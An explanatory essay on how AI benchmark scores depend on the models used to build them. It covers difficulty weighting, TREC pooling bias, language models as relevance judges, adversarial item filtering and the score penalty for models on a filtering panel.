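# How AI Evaluation Results Depend on the Models Used to Build the Evaluation

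## What changes when a measuring tool is built from the models it measures

Developers and researchers compare AI models mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Each task is called an item, and might be a multiple-choice question about chemistry or a request to fix a faulty computer program. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of items a model answered correctly.

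Many benchmarks rely on other models. Their builders drop items that existing models usually answer correctly, estimate an item's difficulty from how many models failed it, or have a model grade answers that can't be marked with a simple key. A measuring tool's reference pool is the set of models whose outputs were used to build or calibrate it. The target model is the one being measured, and it may or may not belong to the pool. A target model can get different results from two versions of the same tool if they were built with different reference pools, even though its abilities haven't changed.

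A model family is a group of models that share a developer line or a common base model, such as chat models that different companies trained further from the same freely downloadable original. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), the judge model receives two models' answers to the same request and grades each from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity. The average difference between the grades determines the result of that "battle". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, an image or a whole model as a point in a space, where greater distance between points means greater difference. An embedding with two numbers per model can be drawn as a flat map, but the lists in use are generally much longer.

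People usually care less about the particular items in a test than about what the score suggests. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly, which readers take as evidence of a hidden property such as reasoning or coding ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this step is always an inference that rests on assumptions. Averaging right and wrong answers assumes that every item is equally informative. Item response theory (IRT), which estimates item difficulty and model ability together from a table of right and wrong answers, drops that assumption and can give two models with equal accuracy different ability estimates. Evaluators then have to estimate how much each item should count, usually from how other models did on it.

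### Norm groups and fixed standards

Educational testing has long had terms for scores that depend on other test takers. The *Assessment Glossary* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a norm-referenced interpretation as one that compares a test taker with the distribution of performance in a specified reference population. A criterion-referenced interpretation instead describes the test taker's standing in relation to a defined domain of knowledge or skill.

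In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), the testing specialist James Popham illustrates the difference with a spelling test drawn from 250 difficult words. On the fixed-standard reading, a pupil who spells 90 percent of the test words correctly has mastered about 90 percent of the list. On the norm-referenced reading, the same pupil may be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spelled. Percentiles worked well for the US military in the Second World War, which wanted the best applicants for a limited number of places, but they are little help to a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can spell.

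Popham insists that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe how a test's results are interpreted, not the test itself. A school district can use one test for years to check mastery, then publish tables comparing each pupil with earlier ones, without changing a question. His point holds for a norm table, which is separate from the test and can be ignored. But the reference models used to build an AI evaluation often affect which items it contains. "The model answered 40 percent of the items correctly" sounds like a result measured against a fixed standard, but if the builders kept only items that most of eight earlier models failed, those eight models helped determine what the test covers. Nobody can remove that comparison without the discarded items.

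### A reversal in which no answer changes

Suppose a test has three questions, and a model earns points for each question it solves equal to the share of models in the reference pool that failed it. This weighting is reasonable because hard questions should count for more. Model X solves Q1 and Q2, while Model Y solves only Q3.

| Reference pool | Failure rate on Q1 | on Q2 | on Q3 | Score of X | Score of Y |
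|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pool B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With pool A, Y leads by 0.9 to 0.4. With pool B, X leads by 1.2 to 0.5. X and Y each gave the same answers both times. X leads whenever the pool's failure rates on Q1 and Q2 add up to more than its failure rate on Q3. This can happen without a mistake in either pool. If Q1 and Q2 are arithmetic and Q3 is contract law, pool A may hold models that calculate well and know little law. Counting correct answers would put X ahead in both cases, but it treats the three questions as equally hard, which is also a guess.

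Rules of this kind are in use. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes "inverse-difficulty weighting", which weights each question in proportion to one divided by its solve rate among the models being ranked. In the example, with weights that add up to one, this formula makes Y lead by 0.8 to 0.2 under pool A and X lead by about 0.71 to 0.29 under pool B. *RankLLM* (2026) computes model strength and question difficulty in one loop, so that a question gains difficulty when strong models fail it and a model gains strength when it solves difficult questions. Its stated premise is that difficulty emerges from the pattern of successes and failures and is not an inherent property of a question.

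### Dependence that does no harm

A change of reference pool is harmless if it turns every score s into a·s + b, with the same positive a and the same b for all target models. The models stay in the same order, and the gaps between their scores are all multiplied by a. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit has the same effect, since it moves zero and changes the size of a degree but doesn't change which of two days was warmer.

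*LLMEval-Fair* (2025), for example, reports each model's absolute score and its score relative to the current best model, which scored 93.67 on the same questions. A model with an absolute score of 80 therefore has a relative score of 85.4. If a new model scored 96, that relative score would drop to 83.3. The other existing models' relative scores would fall by the same proportion, so their order would not change.

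When questions are weighted by how often a pool of models fails them, even a uniform change in the pool can reverse a ranking. Suppose X answers only the first two of three questions correctly and Y answers only the third. With failure rates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, Y leads by 0.5 to 0.4. If a weaker pool fails every question 20 percentage points more often, the rates become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, and X leads by 0.8 to 0.7, because the increase counts twice for X and once for Y.

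Averaging over several benchmarks can have a similar result. The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescale each benchmark so that a lower reference score becomes zero and an upper one becomes one, and during development they replaced the upper references with stronger models. On any single benchmark this only moves the zero and the size of the unit. Now take two invented models and average them over two benchmarks:

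- The lower reference is 40 on both benchmarks, and the upper one is 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding. Model P, with raw scores of 70 and 50, averages 0.625. Model Q, with 60 and 56, averages 0.65 and leads.
- A stronger upper reference in coding, at 80, halves the worth of every coding point. P now averages 0.50 and Q 0.45.

According to the report, its aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they are computed with the same reference set. Recomputing both models' scores with the new set makes them comparable again, but it can change which model ranks higher, as in the example.

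### Participation, family and range effects

The harmful cases differ in how the target model relates to the pool. The three-question rule can illustrate each case if pool A has ten models, of which two failed Q1, two failed Q2 and nine failed Q3.

A participation effect is a change in a model's result because that model was itself in the reference pool. If X joins the pool of ten, its correct answers to Q1 and Q2 lower the failure rate on each from 2/10 to 2/11, and its score falls from 0.40 to 0.36. If Y joined instead, its score would fall from 0.90 to 0.82. Under this rule, joining can only lower a model's score, because the model makes the questions it gets points for look easier. Similarly, Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that when a benchmark keeps the questions few pool members solve, a member's own vote can never raise its score if the answers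 used to select the questions are also the answers scored. The direction of the effect depends on the tool, however, and a judge model that favours its own answers would gain from taking part.

A family effect is a change in a model's result caused by having its relatives in the pool. If X and Y stay outside the pool and four relatives of Y that answer exactly as Y does are added, six of the 14 pool members now fail Q1, six fail Q2 and nine fail Q3. X scores 0.86 and Y scores 0.64, so their order has reversed even though Y never entered the pool. Real relatives agree less closely and would move the scores less. Still, keeping the target model out of the pool does not guarantee an independent measurement.

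A range effect is an error that arises because the target model is stronger than the reference models or works differently from them. Suppose the test gains two questions that all ten pool members fail, one slightly beyond their reach and the other far beyond it. Both are worth 1.0 because the pool's answers can't distinguish them, so a target that solves only the much harder question gets no more credit than one that solves only the other. A difference in method can also cause an error. If the pool multiplies twelve-digit numbers without tools and mostly fails, a target that can run a short program gets high marks for a task that is trivial for it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) raises the concern about strength for methods calibrated on a few reference models, especially when the targets are stronger than most of them.

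The effects can occur together. For example, a developer's new flagship model may well be stronger than every model in a pool that includes three of its predecessors.

### Where a pool can enter

Difficulty weights are only one way that other models' outputs affect a result. The table lists the main ways, with a hypothetical effect for each.

| Point of entry | What the pool's outputs settle | Possible consequence for a target |
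|---|---|---|
| Labels | Which search results human assessors check for relevance | A new search system finds good pages that nobody checked, and the score treats them as misses |
| Choice of items | Which questions stay in the benchmark | The test holds more of what pool members fail |
| Difficulty | How much a solved question counts | Two models change places, as X and Y did |
| Comparison opponents | Whose answers the target's answers compete with | Opponents with a shared weakness make a target look stronger than it would elsewhere |
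| Judges | Which answers count as good | Answers in the style of the judge's own family win more often |
| Coordinates | Which differences a map of models can show | Two models that differ only in Portuguese land on the same point, because the pool wrote only English |

An evaluation can depend on models in several of these ways at once. A benchmark's questions may come from one set of models and its grades from another, and either set may include a model related to the one being evaluated.

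### Circular analysis

The participation effect is closely related to what statisticians call circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same measurements to choose data and then to test them. The standard account is *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009), which deals with brain scans that typically record activity in around 100,000 small volumes called voxels. Researchers often pick out the voxels that respond to the condition of interest and then use the same recordings to measure how strongly those voxels respond. Every recording mixes real effects with noise, so some voxels are chosen by chance, and the measured response then includes the noise that got them chosen.

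Their demonstration used scans of people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team selected voxels using all the data, then split the data into training and test halves and tried to decode from the brain patterns which judgment a person was making. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent, against 50 percent for guessing, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When the team repeated the selection on data independent of the test half, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the judgment in the real scans. Decoding of the object's category fell to about 75 percent but remained statistically significant. Double dipping had produced a false finding about the judgment and inflated a real one about the category. Splitting the data did not prevent this, because the team had already selected the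 voxels using both halves.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, or 42 percent, and could not tell in another 20. They could not assess how large each distortion was, so they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were false. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, later used the term more broadly, for analyses that present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimated that the problem had affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. The narrower sense is the relevant one for benchmarks.

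Kriegeskorte and colleagues count weighting and sorting as forms of selection, so weighting a question by difficulty is selection, just as dropping it is. Selection is harmless if the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect, as when researchers choose a brain region by anatomy alone. Otherwise, they recommend selecting with one part of the data and testing on another.

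The same problem arises when we use a model's own answers to select test questions. If a model guesses on 100 true-or-false questions, it gets about 50 right. If we then keep only the questions it got wrong and score the same answers again, it scores zero. If it guesses again on those questions, it gets about half right. The brain researchers' circularity made the evidence for their hypothesis look stronger, while this selection makes the model look worse. In both cases the error comes from reusing the same noise, and fresh measurements remove it.

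Fresh answers do not remove every effect, though. If a model in the pool is really poor at geometry, its failures bring extra geometry questions into the benchmark, and it will fail many of them on a second attempt too. Related models that share the weakness will also fail many of them, even if none of their answers were used in the selection. A range effect does not depend on reusing answers, so it can apply to a model that did not exist when the builders fixed the questions and their weights.

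## Search evaluation: relevance labels collected from competing systems

Search research has studied this problem longest. To score a search system, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but a large collection holds far too many documents for people to read. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised since 1992, lets the competing systems narrow down the reading. The method is called pooling:

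1. Each group submits one or more runs. A run is a system's ranked lists of documents for all the test queries, which TREC calls topics.
2. For each topic, the organisers take the top documents from a selection of runs, often the top 100, and merge them into one document pool.
3. Human assessors read every document in the document pool and mark it as relevant or not, without knowing which system found it.
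4. The organisers score all runs with these labels and count any unjudged document as irrelevant.

The reference pool here is the set of systems that contributed documents. The method assumes that enough good and varied systems will together find most of the relevant documents.

Suppose systems A and B each contribute their top five documents for one topic, giving eight different documents in total. The assessors mark D1, D2, D4 and D6 as relevant. A year later, system C retrieves D9 and D10, the only other relevant documents in the collection, but nobody has judged them.

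| System | Top five documents | Precision with the existing labels | Precision with complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | D2, D4, D6, D7, D8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | D2, D9, D10, D4, D11 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. C comes last even though it is the best of the three systems. If it had contributed to the document pool, the assessors would have read D9 and D10, and C would have scored 0.8. Contributing can raise a system's precision but never lower it, whereas Li found the opposite for benchmarks that keep the questions models fail. The missing labels also inflate the older systems' recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds. A found three of the six relevant documents, but only four are labeled relevant, so its recall is measured as 0.75 instead of 0.5.

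### The leave-out test

To simulate a future system, we can take a system that contributed, delete the labels for the relevant documents that only it contributed, and score it again. If C had contributed, deleting the labels for D9 and D10 would cut its precision from 0.8 to 0.4. Zobel ran this test on early TREC collections in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). Scores changed by an average of 0.5 percent on TREC-5 and 2.2 percent on TREC-3. Zobel concluded that the comparisons between systems looked reliable, even though the assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. This is possible because missing labels distort a comparison only when they hurt some systems more than others. According to NIST's summary of the study, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics.

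Runs from one organisation tend to return the same documents, so a run can keep most of its labels when the test removes only the documents that no other run found. A stricter version removes everything that a single organisation's runs contributed. With this version, scores changed by an average of 0.8 percent on the main TREC-8 collection and 8.0 percent on the TREC 2001 cross-language collection. The cross-language change was larger because participation was low in some languages. Replacing the human assessors can also change scores by a percent or two, so researchers treat differences of that size as noise.

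The test can miss problems because it can only use systems that already exist. If all the contributors search in similar ways, they find the same documents, and removing any one of them changes little.

### Where pooling failed and where it held

TREC's 2005 news collection, with about a million articles, showed such a gap. Fifty runs contributed their top 55 documents per topic, and most of them favoured documents containing words from the topic's title. One run, from Sabir Research, built its queries from words common in relevant documents from an older collection. About 405 of the 2,750 documents it contributed were relevant and had not been supplied by any other run. When these were not counted as relevant, the run's mean average precision, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents early, fell from 0.266 to 0.202. Only one other run's score fell by more than 8 percent.

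The likely cause was the size of the collection, since a larger collection has more documents containing the title words, and these took up most of the 55 places. On average, a title word appeared in about 72 percent of the known relevant documents, compared with 59 percent for the same topics in an older collection half the size. The average leave-out difference was smaller, at 3.9 percent, in a TREC collection of 25 million web documents from the same year, but the test had little chance of detecting the same bias there because most of the runs had searched with the title words alone.

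Neural search systems, which match texts through learned representations of meaning, raised the same worry about every older collection. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) tested it on the TREC-8 collection from 1999. The collection's makers had judged 86,830 documents for 50 topics, drawn from the top 100 results of 71 runs. The new study added three neural runs, two keyword-based runs and 52 old runs that had not been used to select documents for judging. Assessors then judged the 3,842 unlabelled documents in the top 50 results of these added runs and found only 158, about 4 percent, relevant.

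The team ranked 134 runs with the old labels and again with the enlarged set, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. It was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision in the top ten. Rankings on individual topics could still change a lot. On one topic, the enlarged set added four relevant documents to the 28 already known, and a neural run rose 53 places.

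Voorhees and colleagues also tested how much the collection depended on "manual" runs, in which people had helped with the searching. Only these runs had found 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents, and the newly pooled runs recovered fewer than 100 of them. Deleting the rest, about a fifth of the known relevant documents, barely changed the ranking of systems, with tau staying at 0.98 or above. The manual runs were strong enough to stay ahead on the documents they shared with other systems, and the automatic runs had not found the deleted documents anyway.

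This is good evidence for TREC-8, but the neural runs weren't especially strong. Two of the three scored below BM25, a standard keyword method, partly because their developers had trained them on a different collection. A better neural system might have found more unjudged relevant documents, although the researchers doubted it would find enough to matter.

Shallow document pools did much worse. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) used runs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, where assessors had judged only the top ten documents from each run. They built labels from a random half of the traditional runs and used them to score the other traditional runs and all the neural ones. They kept each participating group's runs together so that no test system had a near-copy among the contributors. They then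 did the same with half of the neural runs, and repeated both procedures ten times. The table gives the average tau between the resulting rankings and those based on documents from all runs, for all test systems together. nDCG@10 gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results, while mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the position of the first relevant one.

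| Task and measure | Labels from traditional systems | Labels from neural systems |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents, nDCG@10 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Whole documents, MRR | −0.19 | 0.84 |
| Short passages, nDCG@10 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Short passages, MRR | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The MRR rankings were useless when the labels came from traditional systems. One missing label at the top of a list can halve a system's reciprocal rank on that query. The difference between the columns is also partly due to size, because the document task had 11 traditional runs and 27 neural ones, which made the traditional halves much smaller. Even when ranking other traditional systems, the traditional halves usually did worse than the neural halves and never did better.

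The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Voorhees and colleagues attribute the difference to collection quality, which depends on how deep the document pools are and how effective and varied the contributing systems are. Their collection of half a million documents has far more judgments per topic than most projects can afford, and larger collections need even deeper pools.

The problem continues with newer systems. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested re-rankers, models that reorder an initial list of search results. On the 2021 Deep Learning queries, human assessors had judged at least 95 percent of the top ten results from two older families of re-rankers, but only 71 to 78 percent of those from Rank1, a newer family that writes out its reasoning before deciding. Rank1 also scored lower, and Meng and colleagues suspect missing labels are the cause.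 They may be right, but most of the unjudged documents in the TREC-8 study turned out to be irrelevant, so new judgments are needed to find out.

### Language models as relevance assessors

A language model can label any document a new system finds, even after the human assessors have finished, which would remove the penalty for unjudged documents. Human assessors also have limited time. NIST received 46 retrieval runs for its 2025 track on systems that search for documents and write answers from them. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that NIST's assessors had time to judge documents from only three runs per group. Microsoft has reportedly used language models alongside expert human labellers for its Bing search engine since late 2022.

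Model labels often produce much the same ranking of systems as human labels. In the 2024 edition of the same TREC track, the organisers compared human labels with those from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade relevance. They found a tau of 0.89 across 75 runs and concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that very weak systems are easy to tell apart and so raise tau. Among the top 20 runs, tau was only 0.51, so the two sets of labels disagreed about roughly a quarter of the pairs of runs. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries and the leading systems were close together. But researchers who propose a new method usually need to compare it with those systems.

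They also simulated what would happen if every system adopted UMBRELA as its final ranking step. This generally improved the search results when judged by human labels, so developers have good reason to do it. But when UMBRELA's labels were also used to score the systems, tau for the top 60 dropped from 0.84 to 0.63, and tau for the top five was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG, where 1 is perfect, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored with human labels. The simulation is an extreme case because it used the same labels for ranking and scoring. Systems that use a different model or prompt would probably gain less.

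In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested for a bias towards model-based rankers without giving the ranker and the assessor identical labels. They compared seven model-based rankers with "oracle" rankings, made by sorting documents by their human labels and adding controlled errors to some of the lists. On the 2019 queries, the error-free oracle had an nDCG@10 of 0.892 under human labels, and the best model-based ranker had 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the assessor, the oracle scored 0.864 and the ranker 0.947. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias in favour of rankers based on language models.

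The reversal is real, but the oracle has a built-in advantage under human labels. Any assessor that disagrees with some of those labels will give it a lower score, whether or not the assessor favors model-based rankers. Switching from human labels to Gemini 1.5 Pro's raised the seven model-based rankers' scores by 0.19 to 0.21, no more than the 0.21 gain for BM25, a plain keyword search, although the model-based rankers had less room to rise. The experiment shows that model assessors can badly underrate a ranking that people prefer, but not how much of this comes from assessors and rankers sharing a method.

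Balog and colleagues found no sign that their assessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred text written by a language model. They had another Gemini model rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and the assessor did not give the rewritten versions higher relevance grades overall. Replacing the originals with rewritten text in the error-free oracle rankings also made no statistically significant difference.

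Meng and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a family effect. They turned eight re-rankers into assessors and had them score one another. Each tended to give the highest scores to itself and other models in its family. The 7-billion-parameter version of the RankLLaMA re-ranker put itself first and the 13-billion version second, while the larger one reversed the order. Some self-preference is almost guaranteed here, since the same relevance score both orders the documents and determines their labels. Yet these two assessors ranked the runs originally submitted to TREC much as people did, with tau between 0.86 and 0.89 for 2019 to 2021. A high correlation across a varied set of systems therefore does not rule out a strong bias towards a few related ones.

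Adding more model assessors may help less than it seems to. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) notes that they often agree more with each other than with people. If a model is used only to fill the gaps in human labels, a new system with many unjudged documents gets more of its labels from the model. Because models tend to be more lenient than people, the new system could end up with an advantage instead of a penalty. Balog and colleagues therefore advise against filling gaps with a model and recommend assessing all compared systems in the same way.

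They still consider model assessors useful for deciding which systems are worth the expense of human evaluation. The choice of measure also matters. On a Brazilian Portuguese collection, *NormasTCU* (2026) found model labels usable for comparing systems by nDCG@10 or MRR, but inadequate for precision or recall in the top ten. The paper suggests using the labels as a stable baseline when a project can afford only one human annotator.

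The design company Canva used a language model to build a search evaluation that avoids much of the circularity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Canva's team had the model generate a document, similar and dissimilar decoys, and queries a user might enter to find the document again. The right answer is known from the start, so nobody has to judge relevance afterwards. The search system contained no language model, and the team later tested promising changes on real users.

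Most other evidence for model assessors comes from systems that were current when people labelled the collection. Dietz and colleagues warn that this evidence can't show whether the same assessors will recognise a better system of a new kind. They propose regularly collecting recent systems, adding their results to the document pools and repeating the comparison with human labels.

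## Test questions selected or written with the help of models

In search evaluation, the reference pool determines which documents people read. In many AI benchmarks, it determines which questions the test contains. Builders turn to models because a test stops being informative once the best models answer almost everything correctly. Leading models already scored over 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues noted in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Builders who want harder items have used models in three ways:

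- They filter an existing dataset and remove the items that one particular model finds easy.
- They ask people to write new items and accept only those that a model gets wrong.
- They have a panel of models answer candidate items and drop the ones that too many members solve.

All three make a test harder for almost every model. They can also make it harder for the models used to build it than for equally able models that weren't used.

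### Removing what one model finds easy

Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced a filter called AFLite in 2020. It relies on one model, known as the adversary, and works in rounds:

1. The builders train the adversary briefly on the task and use it to turn every item into an embedding.
2. They split the items at random, train a simple classifier on the embeddings of one part and have it predict the answers for the rest. They repeat this many times with new splits.
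3. They calculate each item's predictability, which is the share of these predictions that were correct. An item that 80 of 100 classifiers got right has a predictability of 0.8.
4. They remove the most predictable items above a set threshold and start again with the remainder, until a round removes too few items to continue.

AFLite therefore tests whether a simple classifier can predict the correct answer to an item from the adversary's embedding of it, not whether the adversary answers correctly.

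*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how changing the adversary affects a test. The team ran AFLite with 18 adversaries on four English datasets and scored all 18 models on every filtered version. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test how well a model can identify the relationship between the meanings of two sentences, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The team trained the classifiers only on separate training items so that the filter would not learn from the test itself. The models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, had at most 1.5 billion parameters and are now of historical interest, but the experiment isolates the choice of adversary well.

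Stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for all models. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45 percent on the version filtered with the strongest adversary. Guessing among MNLI's three possible answers would give about 33 percent. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary, although strong models still tended to outscore weak ones on the two multiple-choice datasets.

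The unstable order may have little to do with the adversary's particular weaknesses. Phang and colleagues point out that models scoring near chance are partly guessing, so their ranks depend on luck. When the adversary was strong, the models scored between about 35 and 45 percent on MNLI and SNLI. Eighteen models spread over ten points are about 0.6 points apart on average, so a few lucky answers can change their order. Any equally difficult set of questions could have had this effect, whichever model was used to select it.

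Chance is a weaker explanation for the cases where the adversary and the tested model came from the same base model. Nearly all models then fell several places and none rose, whereas random reordering would have moved some of the weaker models up. The team had trained the tested copies separately from the copies used for filtering, so a model could lose places without being the same trained model as the adversary or giving the same answers.

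The filter also tended to keep items that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the labellers agreed less on the items that survived stronger adversaries. Some of these items are probably difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Suppose 200 of 10,000 items have wrong labels, and a filter keeps 1,000 items including all 200. The share of wrong labels rises from 2 to 20 percent, and a model that answers those items correctly is marked wrong.

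### Writing questions until a model fails

Builders can also ask people to write new items instead of filtering old ones, and show the writers immediately whether a model has answered correctly. ANLI, a dataset about the relation between two sentences, was written this way in three rounds, the first against BERT-Large and the other two against RoBERTa-Large. When Phang and colleagues tested a range of models on the last two rounds, most scored near chance, which is about a third correct, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. This suggests that the writers had collected RoBERTa-Large's mistakes. The team drew no firm conclusion about the method, however, because few such datasets existed and only two of the models used to build them were among those tested.

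Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects, uses a similar rule. State-of-the-art models try each question before a specialist can submit it, and the organisers reject any that the models answer correctly. Human experts then review the remaining questions in two stages. Phan and colleagues interpret the low scores of leading models as evidence of a significant gap between current models and human experts on closed-ended academic questions.

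Low scores are easier to interpret for models that had no part in the filtering. Suppose there are 100 candidate questions and two equally good models that each solve 20, with 10 in common. If the organisers filter with only the first model, they remove the 20 questions it solved and keep 80. The first model's original answers now score zero, while the second model still solves 10 of the 80, or 12.5 percent. If the first model answered the remaining questions again, it would get some right, but the comparison would still favour the second. The filter models' low scores are partly a result of the filtering, and a later model can score higher without knowing more.

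*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a much milder filter for a test with the opposite aim. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the test measures how consistently models answer them correctly. Each of five models tried every newly written question four times, and a question qualified if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If each model answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error is still 64 percent, so the rule admits many questions that the five models almost always answer correctly. That helps explain why the five best models in the final results answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt.

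For variants of these questions, the team added two models to the panel. It then kept a set only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and removed other sets for errors or ambiguity. None of the 18 models in the main results was on either panel, and 16 of them were released after the team finished collecting questions. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were selected to expose models' blind spots and don't represent everyday requests. They also disclose that outputs from evaluated models influenced the later quality checks and the choice of which variants to drop.

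The paper reports, as reassurance, that the newer models do about equally well on the original questions and the variants. This shows that the two kinds of question are similar, but both had passed a filter based on model failures. Comparing filtered questions with similar unfiltered ones would be a better test of the filter's effect.

The selection process may also have favored some developers' models over others. All 18 models tested come from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. The seven-model panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so Google's and Anthropic's models had more chances to add questions they found difficult. OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place on the strictest measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row across four related questions. They may simply be better, and nothing in the results shows that the panel helped them.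 But even a small selection effect could be visible on this measure because it magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 6.6 points behind the leader on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure.

### How a panel member's own vote lowers its score

When a panel of models filters questions, no single model's answers determine which ones stay. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved and that meet some other criteria. Li worked out how such rules affect the panel members by comparing a panel that includes a given member with one in which an outside model replaces it.

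In this example, a panel of four models screens ten items and keeps those that fewer than two of the models pass. Three of the models stay the same, and the fourth is either model A or an outside model, U. For simplicity, U passes only items 7 and 8.

| Items | Passes among the other three members | A | U | If A votes | If U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | passes | fails | kept | kept |
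| 3 and 4 | 0 | fails | fails | kept | kept |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | passes | fails | removed | kept |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | fails | passes | kept | removed |
| 9 and 10 | 2 or more | fails | fails | removed | removed |

If A votes on which items to include, the test has six items and both models score 2/6. If U votes instead, the test again has six items, but A scores 4/6 and U scores 0/6. Each model's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference in scores comes from the choice of items.

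The fourth vote matters only for items 5 to 8, where the other members' votes are one pass short of removal. A's vote keeps the borderline items that A fails and removes the ones it passes. The effect therefore always runs in the same direction, which we can prove by counting. Let c be the number of items that stay in the test under both panels, and s the number of those that A passes. Another e items stay only if A votes, and A fails all of them. Another l items stay only if U votes, and A passes all of them. A's two scores are then:

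- s / (c + e) if A votes
- (s + l) / (c + l) if U votes

Adding e failures to the test can't raise A's score above s/c, and adding l passes can't lower it below s/c, so the second score is at least as high as the first. This also holds if no items stay under both panels, because A then scores zero with its own vote. In the example, c is 4 and s, e and l are all 2. The same reasoning applies to any panel, any set of items and any threshold of this kind.

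The proof requires that the same outputs are used for voting and scoring. If the models generate new answers for scoring, A's vote will still usually hurt A's result, but it is not certain to.

### The size of the penalty

Li estimated the penalty from archived results for more than a hundred models on BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and 75 systems on MMLU. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and applied the published rules. To measure the effect on a member, Li compared a panel in which an outside model replaced that member with one in which the same outside model replaced a different member. Simply removing the member and looking at its score would not be a fair comparison, because replacing any member changes the whole test slightly.

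On BigCodeBench, a member of an eight-model panel lost 4.07 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 3.71 to 4.37. With 96 members the loss was 0.39 points, so making the panel 12 times as large reduced the loss about tenfold. On MMLU the loss was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64, about a sixfold reduction for a panel eight times as large.

Enlarging the panel reduced the loss from a member's relatives less than the loss from the member itself. A large random panel is likely to include several models from the same line, Li's term for models whose names indicate a shared family. With 64 members, the loss on MMLU was 1.03 points when Li replaced only the member and about 1.7 points when Li also replaced its relatives. Across panel sizes, the relatives added between 0.25 and 1.26 points to the loss on MMLU and between 0.09 and 0.25 on BigCodeBench.

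Scoring panel members on fresh answers removed only part of their penalty. BigCodeBench gives each task in two formats, a detailed description called Complete and a shorter instruction called Instruct. Li let eight-member panels vote with their Complete answers and then scored the members on their Instruct answers. The members lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used to vote. The scores of ten models outside the panel hardly changed, so the members' excess loss was 1.22 points. The penalty in the format not used for voting was about a third of the original across panel sizes from 4 to 64, including when the formats were swapped. The other two-thirds or so therefore depended on the particular answers or on the task format. The remaining third probably reflects lasting weaknesses in the models, although the two formats share the same tasks and models and so aren't independent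 experiments.

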